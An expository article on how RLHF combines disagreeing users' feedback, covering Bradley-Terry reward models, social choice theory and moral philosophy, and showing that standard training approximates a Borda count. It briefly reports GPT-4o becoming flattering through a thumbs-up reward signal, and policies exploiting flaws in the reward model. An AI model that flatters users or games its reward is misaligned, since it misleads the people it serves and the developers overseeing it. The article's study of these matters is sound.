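# Combining feedback from many users in AI value learning without erasing individual perspectives

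## What happens when an AI system learns from people who disagree?

Value learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot define good behaviour precisely. Nobody has an exact formula for a helpful explanation or a tactful refusal, but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a scoring function to people's judgments and then train the system to score well on it.

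People who give feedback want different things from an AI system. Some like long answers and others short ones, and some want the system to refuse requests that others think harmless. A user's perspective is how they rank or value the possible responses, together with their reasons. Standard training gives each response a single score, so it has to settle these disagreements, often in a way that nobody chose. What happens to a user whose perspective few others share, and whether that user still counts as a separate person in the result, depends on how the developer combines the feedback.

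### From judgments to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using it on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Five years later, a team at OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

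RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format for answering, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. RLHF handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and people are likely to differ on these.

To collect feedback, developers have a model generate several responses to a prompt, the text a user types, and ask people to judge them. People can rate each response, for instance from 1 to 5, or make pairwise comparisons, judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers mostly train on comparisons, according to Lambert. In some interfaces, people also rate how much better the preferred response is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly keep only the record of which response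 won. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters, the people they paid to give feedback, rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons.

Ordinary users supply feedback too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The new signal probably helped make the model flattering and too ready to agree, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after it started the release. Developers also use judgments from other AI models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

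The next step turns the judgments into a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

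Equal scores give a chance of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. If 60% of judgments favour y, a gap of about 0.41 reproduces that share, while a 90% share requires a gap of about 2.2. Only gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions.

To find the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model predicts the recorded judgments:

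Loss = −Σ log P(winner preferred to loser)

The loss is a sum over every comparison in the dataset. When two scores differ by 2.2, a judgment that matches the prediction adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that contradicts it adds about 2.3. Every judgment therefore influences the fitted scores, which settle where those influences balance.

Finally the developer trains the language model itself. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so researchers treat it as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training moves the policy toward high-scoring responses and charges a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

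maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a policy optimized too hard for the score starts to exploit flaws in the reward model.

The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, β, matters a good deal for people in the minority. If training reaches the exact optimum, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is its score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) restate this standard result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, and a 60–40 split in preferences gives them a score gap of 0.41. At β = 1, the trained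 model produces the favoured response 1.5 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, it does so about 58 times as often, and the response that 40% of people preferred almost disappears.

### Where the users drop out

Each record in the training data contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The loss has no term for who made the judgment. The reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input and returns one number.

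Suppose one response beats another in 60 of 100 comparisons. Sixty people could firmly prefer the first and forty firmly prefer the second, or all hundred could be nearly indifferent, each with a 60% chance of picking the first on any given day. Once the developer pools the comparisons, the two cases look the same, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives the same score gap of 0.41.

About 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the feedback for InstructGPT. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there was no way to tell whether a second person would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable", and suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately. Where several raters do judge the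 same pair, developers often take a majority vote before training the reward model, which means it is never trained on the dissenting judgments. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the outcome as a single compromise around which later training concentrates the system's behaviour.

### Disagreement as noise and as real difference

How worrying this is depends on why people disagree. One interpretation is that disagreement is noise, meaning that one response is better but raters sometimes miss this because they lose focus or the instructions were unclear. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label of a piece of data".

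RLHF adopted this reading early on. Christiano and colleagues described a single "human overseer", although contractors made the comparisons, and their model allowed for a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods generally treat people's preferences as noisy reflections of one true reward function.

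Some disagreements are well explained as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of responses on which raters had split. One prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one of the responses offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who prefers that response has most likely missed the error. Pooling helps here because, if raters err independently and are right more often than not, a majority of them is more reliable than any one rater. The outvoted rater also has little reason to object, since they wanted the correct answer too.

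Another prompt in the same study is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Raters also split here, between a 356-word response that works through the considerations and a 53-word response saying that it depends on personal preference. Neither side is mistaken, so asking more people would only measure the split more precisely. On this second reading, the disagreement reflects a real difference in perspective, and pooling the ratings gives some users an answer they did not want.

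Zhang and colleagues estimated how common each kind is, using two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of responses. Raters disagreed substantially about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by hand. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. These shares are rough because the samples were small, a disagreement could have several causes, and the three authors who checked the sorting agreed with each other only moderately. Still, errors were so much less common than differences of taste and interpretation that noise looks like a poor general explanation for why raters disagree.

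A reward model could in principle reflect disagreement among raters, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a close vote between two responses implies a small gap between their scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models they trained did not do this reliably. The models gave similar gaps to pairs that divided raters and pairs that raters agreed on, even when the training data included every rater's judgment rather than just the majority's.

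The InstructGPT data point somewhat the other way, because the raters had a good deal in common. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data almost as accurately as those of raters in it (69.6% against 72.4%). But OpenAI had selected the raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so they are weak evidence about the wider public.

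Both readings can also apply to the same judgment. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement among raters to the material, the task and the raters themselves, and notes that these interact. An ambiguous sentence, for example, may divide raters by group identity. The survey separates random variation from systematic variation, and a model can learn only the systematic kind.

A rater may also have no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that disagreement is noise when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable attitudes, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many plain judgments of quality meet these conditions. Judgments about values often do not, and survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people who must answer will do so even without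 a preference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, a large effect for what looks like routine cleaning. This does not show that all the removed judgments were uninformative, and they hold that a preference formed on the spot can carry partial information.

### Ten users and three answers

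Disagreement is hardest for any method to handle when everyone has a settled view and nobody has made a mistake. In a small example, ten users judge three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. The answers might differ in length or in how they treat a contested moral question, but the example depends only on their utilities, the numbers that measure how good each answer is for each user. Utilities show how strongly a user prefers one answer to another, as well as the order in which the user ranks them.

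| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six users | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | A, then C, then B |
| Each of four users | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | B, then C, then A |
| Average of all ten | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | |

The averages make sense only if a utility of 0.7 means the same thing for every user. A developer who collects pairwise comparisons would see only which answer each user picked, not the utilities.

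Instead of always giving the same answer, the system could use a lottery, which picks a response at random with the same fixed probabilities for every user. A coin toss between A and B, for example, is worth 0.5 on average to each of the ten users, less than C is worth to any of them.

Different rules for combining these ten perspectives choose different answers, or different lotteries. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. It developed around voting, and its researchers have long known that the same preferences can produce different winners under different rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each put a different option first. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, concludes that choosing a rule is already a value judgment.

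Few researchers had connected this theory to the training of modern AI systems before 2023. That December, a workshop in Berkeley brought the two fields together, and the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues drew on its discussions. Work on the subject then grew quickly. By June 2026, Halpern and colleagues could survey formal results on which voting rule RLHF resembles, where that rule fails, and what developers might use instead.

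## What would it mean to preserve a person's standing?

A user has standing when they count as a separate person in the result, not only as a contribution to a total. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether adding up people's interests gives each person this standing or takes it away. They mostly argued about laws and the distribution of goods, but the same question comes up whenever a developer combines many people's judgments into one score.

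### The case for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi published the strongest argument for adding in 1955. Utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, had mostly taken the adding for granted. Harsanyi derived it from premises that do not mention addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state them roughly as follows:

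- Each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory. Every outcome has a utility for that person, and one prospect is better than another if its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
- The moral evaluation of prospects follows expected utility theory as well.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the Pareto premise, a form of unanimity.

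From these premises it follows that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals.

Utilities in this argument are derived from people's preferences between gambles. In the example of the ten users, answer C has a utility of 0.6 for each of the four who like B best. On Harsanyi's approach, this means they would be indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A, the answer they like least.

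Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof needs only two people. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and each has a utility scale that runs from 0 for their least favourite fruit to 1 for their favourite. Write W(a, b) for the moral value of an outcome worth a to Ann and b to Bob, and set W(0, 0) to zero. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them their least favourite fruit. In the other, heads gives only Ann the fruit she likes, and tails gives only Bob the fruit he likes. Under both tosses Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the Pareto premise they are equally good morally:

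½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

Since W(0, 0) is zero, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b), where the first term depends only on Ann and the second only on Bob. When Bob's outcome is fixed, the moral ranking of gambles has to match Ann's own ranking, so W(a, 0) must be her utility times some positive weight. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so W is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, by imagining an observer who has the same chance of turning out to be any member of society. A rational observer in that position would choose whatever gives the highest average utility.

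*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers who argue for combining preferences usually appeal to this theorem. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, warns that an AI that does anything other than add up preferences may make a choice that is bad for everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to align AI with what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.) The warning is correct for an AI that obeys expected utility theory, because any rule other than a weighted sum must then violate the Pareto premise somewhere.

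Critics have attacked each premise. In one coin toss, Ann and Bob always end up equally well off, and in the other, one of them always loses out. Anyone who cares about inequality in the final outcome can deny that the tosses are morally equal, even though each person has the same chances in both. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to using expected utility for moral evaluation. If Ann and Bob both want the only apple, giving it to Ann outright and tossing a coin for it have the same expected total, but the coin toss seems fairer.

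The argument also holds only if people agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's result does not extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where people form their own. Two duellists may both prefer to fight because each is sure of winning, but their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. This restriction matters for AI systems because their users disagree about facts as well as values.

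Another objection, from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, is that Harsanyi's utilities need not be amounts of well-being. Suppose people are cautious about gambling with their own well-being, so that their utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their total well-being is the same, but their total utility is about 3.2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point and add that the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is correct to be cautious about one's own prospects, the theorem implies favouring the worse off. Harsanyi's argument therefore strongly supports adding something up, but on its own it does not support ignoring how well-being is distributed.

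### The separateness of persons

The best-known objection to adding comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He traces the appeal of utilitarianism to an analogy between a society and a single person. A person may sensibly accept a loss this year for a larger gain next year, and it can seem that a society should likewise accept losses for some members in return for larger gains for others. To make the analogy work, utilitarians imagined an impartial spectator who sympathises with everyone and combines all their desires into one system, as if they belonged to one person. Rawls objects that the person who gives something up this year is also the one who benefits later, whereas in a society the gain may go to somebody else.

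Rawls proposes that people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. He thinks that people who regard one another as equals would not agree to a lasting loss for themselves just because others gained more. They would instead choose equal basic rights and allow only those economic inequalities that benefit everyone, especially the worst off. The maximin rule applies a similar concern for the worst off to AI training.

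Harsanyi's observer also does not know who they will be, but treats this as a gamble with equal odds, so the observer is one person weighing one set of prospects. Rawls's complaint applies fairly directly to that argument. It applies less well to the aggregation theorem, which uses no spectator and relies on each person's own evaluation of their prospects. Rawls calls the spectator the most natural route to utilitarianism but not the only one, and allows that a contract among equals might in the end justify some version of it. So his diagnosis of how utilitarians go wrong does not cover every argument for adding up utilities. His complaint about the result, that a large enough gain for some can outweigh any loss for others, still stands.

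Two other American philosophers took the complaint further. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social being who lives through both the losses and the gains, only different people with their own lives. He concluded that each person has rights that limit what anyone may do to them in pursuit of a larger total. Thomas Nagel, in "Equality" (1979), proposed looking at a choice from each person's point of view separately, then picking the result that is least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object to it.

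T. M. Scanlon built a general theory of right and wrong on a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An action is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on how it compares with other individuals' objections to the alternatives. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for a very large audience. Utilitarianism implies that, with enough viewers, it would be right to let Jones suffer until the match ends. Scanlon holds that the number of viewers makes no difference, because no single viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's.

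This verdict is attractive, but the ban on adding causes a problem in other cases. If a rescuer can save either one person or five, and all six face the same harm, none of the five has a stronger complaint than the one. Scanlon argued that the additional people break the tie, but critics have questioned whether that brings adding back in.

The philosopher John Broome treats fairness as separate from the total good. In "Fairness" (1990), he distinguishes claims, which are reasons owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person something. Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. In one of his examples, someone must be sent on a mission that will probably kill them. One candidate would do the job better than the others but has the same claim to stay alive. Sending that person may do the most good, but it is unfair to them, and drawing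 lots would be fairer. When people have claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance of getting it. Broome does not think fairness always wins, and he accepts that it may be right to send the best candidate when a lot is at stake.

### Does equal weight already respect each person?

Utilitarians have an answer to the charge that they ignore the separateness of persons. A sum with equal weights counts everyone equally and includes only what is good for individuals, so no state or culture has interests of its own that could override theirs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say the Pareto premise expresses "ethical individualism". They also point out that Harsanyi's observer has to judge each life by the tastes of the person living it, which they see as a way of respecting that person's perspective.

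The answer is partly right, because equal weighting rules out some familiar ways of disregarding people. If two of the ten users exchanged preferences, the averages would stay the same, so it makes no difference who holds a view. Each user's utility also affects the average equally, whether that user is among the six or the four.

How well the four do, however, depends on how much the six value C. With the original utilities, C has the highest average, 0.66, and the four do reasonably well. If the six value C at 0.5 instead of 0.7, its average falls to 0.54, below the 0.60 for A, and a system that maximises the average gives everyone A. The four then get nothing they value, although their preferences have not changed and still carry full weight. The system chooses C only if the six value it above 0.6.

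A utilitarian can reply that we should judge a rule over many prompts, since people who lose on one will win on others. That is true only if the losers change from prompt to prompt. Imagine 100 prompts with the altered utilities, so that the system gives answer A every time. If chance decides which six users are in the majority on each prompt, every user can expect a total utility of about 60. If the same six users are in the majority every time, they get 100 each and the other four get zero. The sum over all ten users is 600 in both cases. People who disagree because of their religion or politics are likely to be on the same side repeatedly, and those in the minority would then suffer the kind of lasting loss that Rawls thought equals would refuse.

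It is also unclear what should have equal weight. The table puts every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user who barely cares about the question counts as much as one with a great deal at stake. Suppose the question matters three times as much to each of the four users in the minority as to each of the others. Multiplying the minority's utilities by three gives totals of 6 for A, 12 for B and 11.4 for C, so the minority's favourite, B, wins. Both versions give everyone equal weight in some sense. Harsanyi's gambles cannot settle which is right, because they show how a person compares outcomes but not how one person's stakes compare with another's.

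However, refusing ever to add up different people's complaints is not a good alternative. If only the largest complaint counted, one user's strong dislike of an answer could decide the matter against any number of users who disliked the alternative almost as much. Utilitarians are right that a rule has to make trade-offs between people somewhere. Equal weighting is a form of respect that secures a person's influence on the result, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what they get.

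### What writers on AI have made of the dispute

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that AI developers do not have to decide which moral theory is true. He reasons that even someone who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everybody else of it, and a system built on it would impose one group's values on the rest. He concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

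Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles for AI. The first is to start from what people already agree on, perhaps for different reasons, and the leading candidate is human rights. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give a system little guidance on what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. The second is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which might require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. The third is to combine people's views, by adding up their preferences or by holding discussions and votes. Gabriel is wary of continuously adding up preferences, because they are often inconsistent and maximising ignores distribution. The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of mild conditions.

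Gabriel also makes a technical point that bears on Rawls's objection. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total, which gives it the same structure as utilitarianism. A right is a claim that should not be overridden just to raise the total, and Gabriel thinks it may be hard to guarantee that a system built to maximise will respect rights. If so, the usual training methods make it easier to follow Harsanyi than Nozick or Scanlon.

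Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, ask what developers owe to the people an AI system affects. They criticise two common alignment goals, which are to make a system follow human intentions and to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Both goals leave gaps when several parties have a stake in what the system does. More seriously, in their view, neither accounts for the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may hold quite different values. They argue that developers should instead align systems with principles produced by a fair process.

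This makes a person's standing depend partly on the procedure, not only on the result. Someone who loses under a fair process has at least been given a reason that was addressed to them too. But developers still have to decide what makes a process fair, and the process often includes a rule for combining views. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's proposal, uses Broome's work to address this and concludes that AI systems should make some decisions at random so that weaker claims also get a chance. The argument is strongest for very large-scale systems, because the same people could otherwise lose everywhere.

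Other philosophers doubt that existing methods come close to this standard. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine RLHF, crowdsourcing and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. They conclude that none of these methods can adequately justify a system's answers to moral questions on which reasonable people disagree, or make those answers politically legitimate.

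Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the judgments developers collect may be the wrong thing to add up. Harsanyi's theorem makes most sense for what they call welfare preferences, a person's preferences about how their own life goes. They distinguish these from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns, and from elicited preferences, which people express when a developer asks them. The three can differ. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted short stories, and adding up their answers could be a fair guide to their immediate enjoyment. But many of the same users might think, all things considered, that the model should not do it.

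RLHF data are often even further from measuring welfare. Developers ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, and a rater can answer without any personal stake. If most raters do not notice a kind of insult that hurts a small group, pooling their judgments produces a model that repeats it, which could easily lower the total well-being of everyone affected. So even if Harsanyi's argument is correct, it does not necessarily justify pooling comparisons.

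Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways of combining judgments for such cases. Copyright holders could have a veto over the copying of their work, which follows Scanlon's idea that some objections override a majority's wishes. For judgments of harm, developers could give more weight to the people most exposed to it, who tend to know more about it. In the longer run, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system and, where no agreement exists, to use the standards that people would hypothetically agree on. Hypothetical agreement is easier to obtain, but somebody has to predict it, and users in a minority may reasonably distrust the prediction.

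A related worry is that comparisons leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) observes that a ranking looks the same whether it comes from a considered value, an impulse or social pressure. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings make a disagreement with arguments on both sides look like a difference in taste.

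### Five tests of standing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing the rule a training method uses with the standard for judging it. A developer can use majority voting without believing that majorities are always right. The dispute over adding suggests several standards, and a rule that meets one may fail another. The table applies five tests to a system that gives all ten users answer C.

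| Test | What it requires | Always giving C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Each user's input counts the same | Depends on how the developer chose C |
| Acceptability | No one gets a result they could reasonably reject | Does well |
| Share | Each view appears in the output | Fails |
| Recoverability | An observer can still tell which views users held, and how many held each | Fails |
| Protected say | Some matters are a person's own to decide | Depends on the matter |

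For a utilitarian, a person's standing is preserved if the rule for choosing an answer gives everyone equal weight. A developer who picks C because it has the highest average utility meets this test, but one who picks C out of personal taste does not, even though users see the same text.

Acceptability comes from Nagel and Scanlon. The four would rather have B, which would raise their utility from 0.6 to 1 but lower that of the six from 0.7 to 0. The six would rather have A, which would raise their utility by 0.3 each but lower that of the four by 0.6 each. In both cases, those who want the change would gain less than the others would lose, so neither group has a strong case for rejecting C. Utilities are only a stand-in here, since Scanlon's test is about reasons. If C violated a user's deepest convictions, a utility of 0.6 might not capture the objection.

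The share test is close to Broome's idea of proportional satisfaction, although he was writing about claims, not opinions. A system that always gives C never gives the answer that either group likes best. Both groups' views might still appear if C described them, but the example doesn't require that. A lottery that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would pass the share test. But it is worth 0.6 to each of the six users and 0.4 to each of the four, so every user would be better off with C. Anyone who prefers the lottery needs a reason other than these users' utilities, such as that people who ask about a contested question should encounter the views that others actually hold.

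Recoverability concerns what an observer can learn afterwards. Ten users who all loved C would produce the same output as these ten, so the output hides the disagreement. With the 60–40 lottery, someone who asked the question many times could estimate the split. A developer could also pass the test by publishing the users' judgments alongside the system, without changing its answers. Edelman and colleagues' point about reasons suggests a more demanding version of the test, in which the record also includes why people held their views.

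The idea of protected say comes from Nozick's account of rights. Whether a user has it depends on what the disagreement is about. If answers A, B and C differ only in length, each user could reasonably expect to choose the length of the answers they read, and giving everyone C takes that choice away. If the answers are public statements on a disputed moral question, no single user has a special claim to choose among them.

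Sen showed in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) that protecting even a few personal choices can conflict with following unanimous preferences. In his example, a prude and a man Sen calls lewd share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. These three rankings form a cycle, so no option is best.

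The circle arises because both men care about what the other one reads. Users of AI systems have similar preferences, such as wanting a system to refuse other people's requests. One solution is to leave such preferences out of the total. Rawls similarly holds that people who enjoy seeing others have less liberty have no claim to that enjoyment. To exclude these preferences, a developer would first have to identify them, but a pairwise comparison does not record whether the rater was thinking of their own use of the system or of someone else's.

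## What rule does standard training apply to disagreement?

When users disagree, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses in roughly the same order as the Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

Among the ten users, A earns two points from each of the six who like it best and nothing from the other four, for a total of 12. C is second in every ranking and earns 10, and B earns 8. A therefore wins, although C has the highest average utility. The Borda score expresses this count as the average share of users who prefer a response to each of its rivals. It is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B.

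### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof is short under ideal conditions, in which the developer has unlimited comparisons, compares every pair of responses equally often, and lets each response take any score. It starts from how the loss changes when the developer slightly raises the score of one response, y:

change in loss per unit of r(y) = Σ [predicted share preferring y to z − actual share preferring y to z]

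The sum is over y's rivals, z. Raising r(y) lowers the loss if the predicted shares add up to less than the actual ones, and lowering r(y) does so if they add up to more. At the best fit, neither change can lower the loss, so the two totals are equal. The actual total is y's Borda score times the number of rivals.

It remains to show that a larger total means a higher fitted score. Compare each response with itself as well and count this as a tie, which adds one half to every total. The predicted total for a response with score t is then

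f(t) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−[t − r(z)]))

where the sum now runs over all the responses. The function f is the same for every response, and each term in it increases with t. So if one response has a higher Borda score than another, it must also have a higher fitted score.

For the ten users, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The model predicts that 57% of users prefer A to C and 63% prefer A to B, but the true share is 60% in both cases. Each prediction is off by about three percentage points, but the two add up to 120%, as the true shares do.

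This result is much older than RLHF. Chess tournaments in the 1920s usually had all players meet each other the same number of times and ranked them by games won. Zermelo (2001, first published in 1928), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, thought this worked well unless a tournament broke off early, leaving some players with fewer games than others. He introduced what is now called the Bradley-Terry model to handle such cases. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, explains that Zermelo also proved that, in a complete tournament, the model ranks players in the same order as their total scores. Lester Ford proved it again in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest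 to the one researchers now apply to reward models.

Glickman also reports a 1963 result by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber. Among models based on the difference between two players' strengths, only the logistic model always gives the same ranking as total scores. A developer who used a different curve would therefore be using a slightly different voting rule.

Real reward models meet the ideal conditions only approximately. Developers have few comparisons for each prompt, and a reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one response's score also changes others. The theorem is best read as describing the target of training.

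### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the Borda result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. When many people give feedback, this includes their identities, the instructions each rater followed, and whatever caused a rater to make a mistake. They prove that standard training combines judgments across hidden context by Borda count.

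In the paper's main example, a company builds a chatbot to advise high school students on applying to college, and asks its customers which responses are more helpful. Most customers have high incomes and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but low-income students may miss information they need to afford college.

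Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and reading about the grant lowers their utility by 0.1 each and raises everyone else's by 1. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.12, but when the two responses are compared, 80% of users prefer the one that leaves it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their account on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless. They compared how trained reward models scored responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response higher for 52% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both. The combined model had no information about which question a rater had answered,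 so its scores were a compromise between the two, even on prompts where most people would want safety to come first. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose learning a range of scores for each response, which can show developers where judgments conflict.

### How the Borda count differs from average utility

The Borda count scores a response only by the share of other responses that each user ranks below it. The six users who prefer A all rank C in the middle, whether its utility to them is 0.7 or 0.1. That difference changes which answer has the highest average utility, but the Borda count picks A either way.

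Very strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average. In the college example, this harms the students with the most at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the opposite policy is also dangerous, because a small group could capture a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) construct a similar case in which the "voters" are questions and the options are strategies for answering them. One strategy has the highest total utility but isn't the best for any single question. It gets 3 Borda points and loses to a strategy with 4. They argue that careful habits such as backtracking (returning to an earlier step and trying again) can lose this way because they look unnecessary on most questions.

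Whether the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, as Halpern and colleagues and most other descriptions say, depends on which other answers are available. In these examples, C is the broadly acceptable answer for the ten users, and it loses. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is added, and every user ranks it just below C. A second place is now worth two points instead of one, so C's total rises from 10 to 20. A gains a point only from the six users who rank it first, so its total rises from 12 to 18. C now wins, although six of the ten users still prefer A. Critics of the Borda count complain that it can favour bland options for this reason, and a developer might see the same tendency in a chatbot.

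All of this assumes that users always pick the answer they prefer. If they instead chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities as the scores, they would make more mistakes when two answers were close in value, so the comparisons would contain some information about how strongly people felt. With only A, B and C on the list, C would win, with a Borda score of 0.54 to A's 0.52. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility when, among other conditions, the variation caused by hidden context follows the same pattern for every response. That condition is plausible for careless errors but much less so for disagreements about values, since opinions vary more about a divisive answer than about a bland one.

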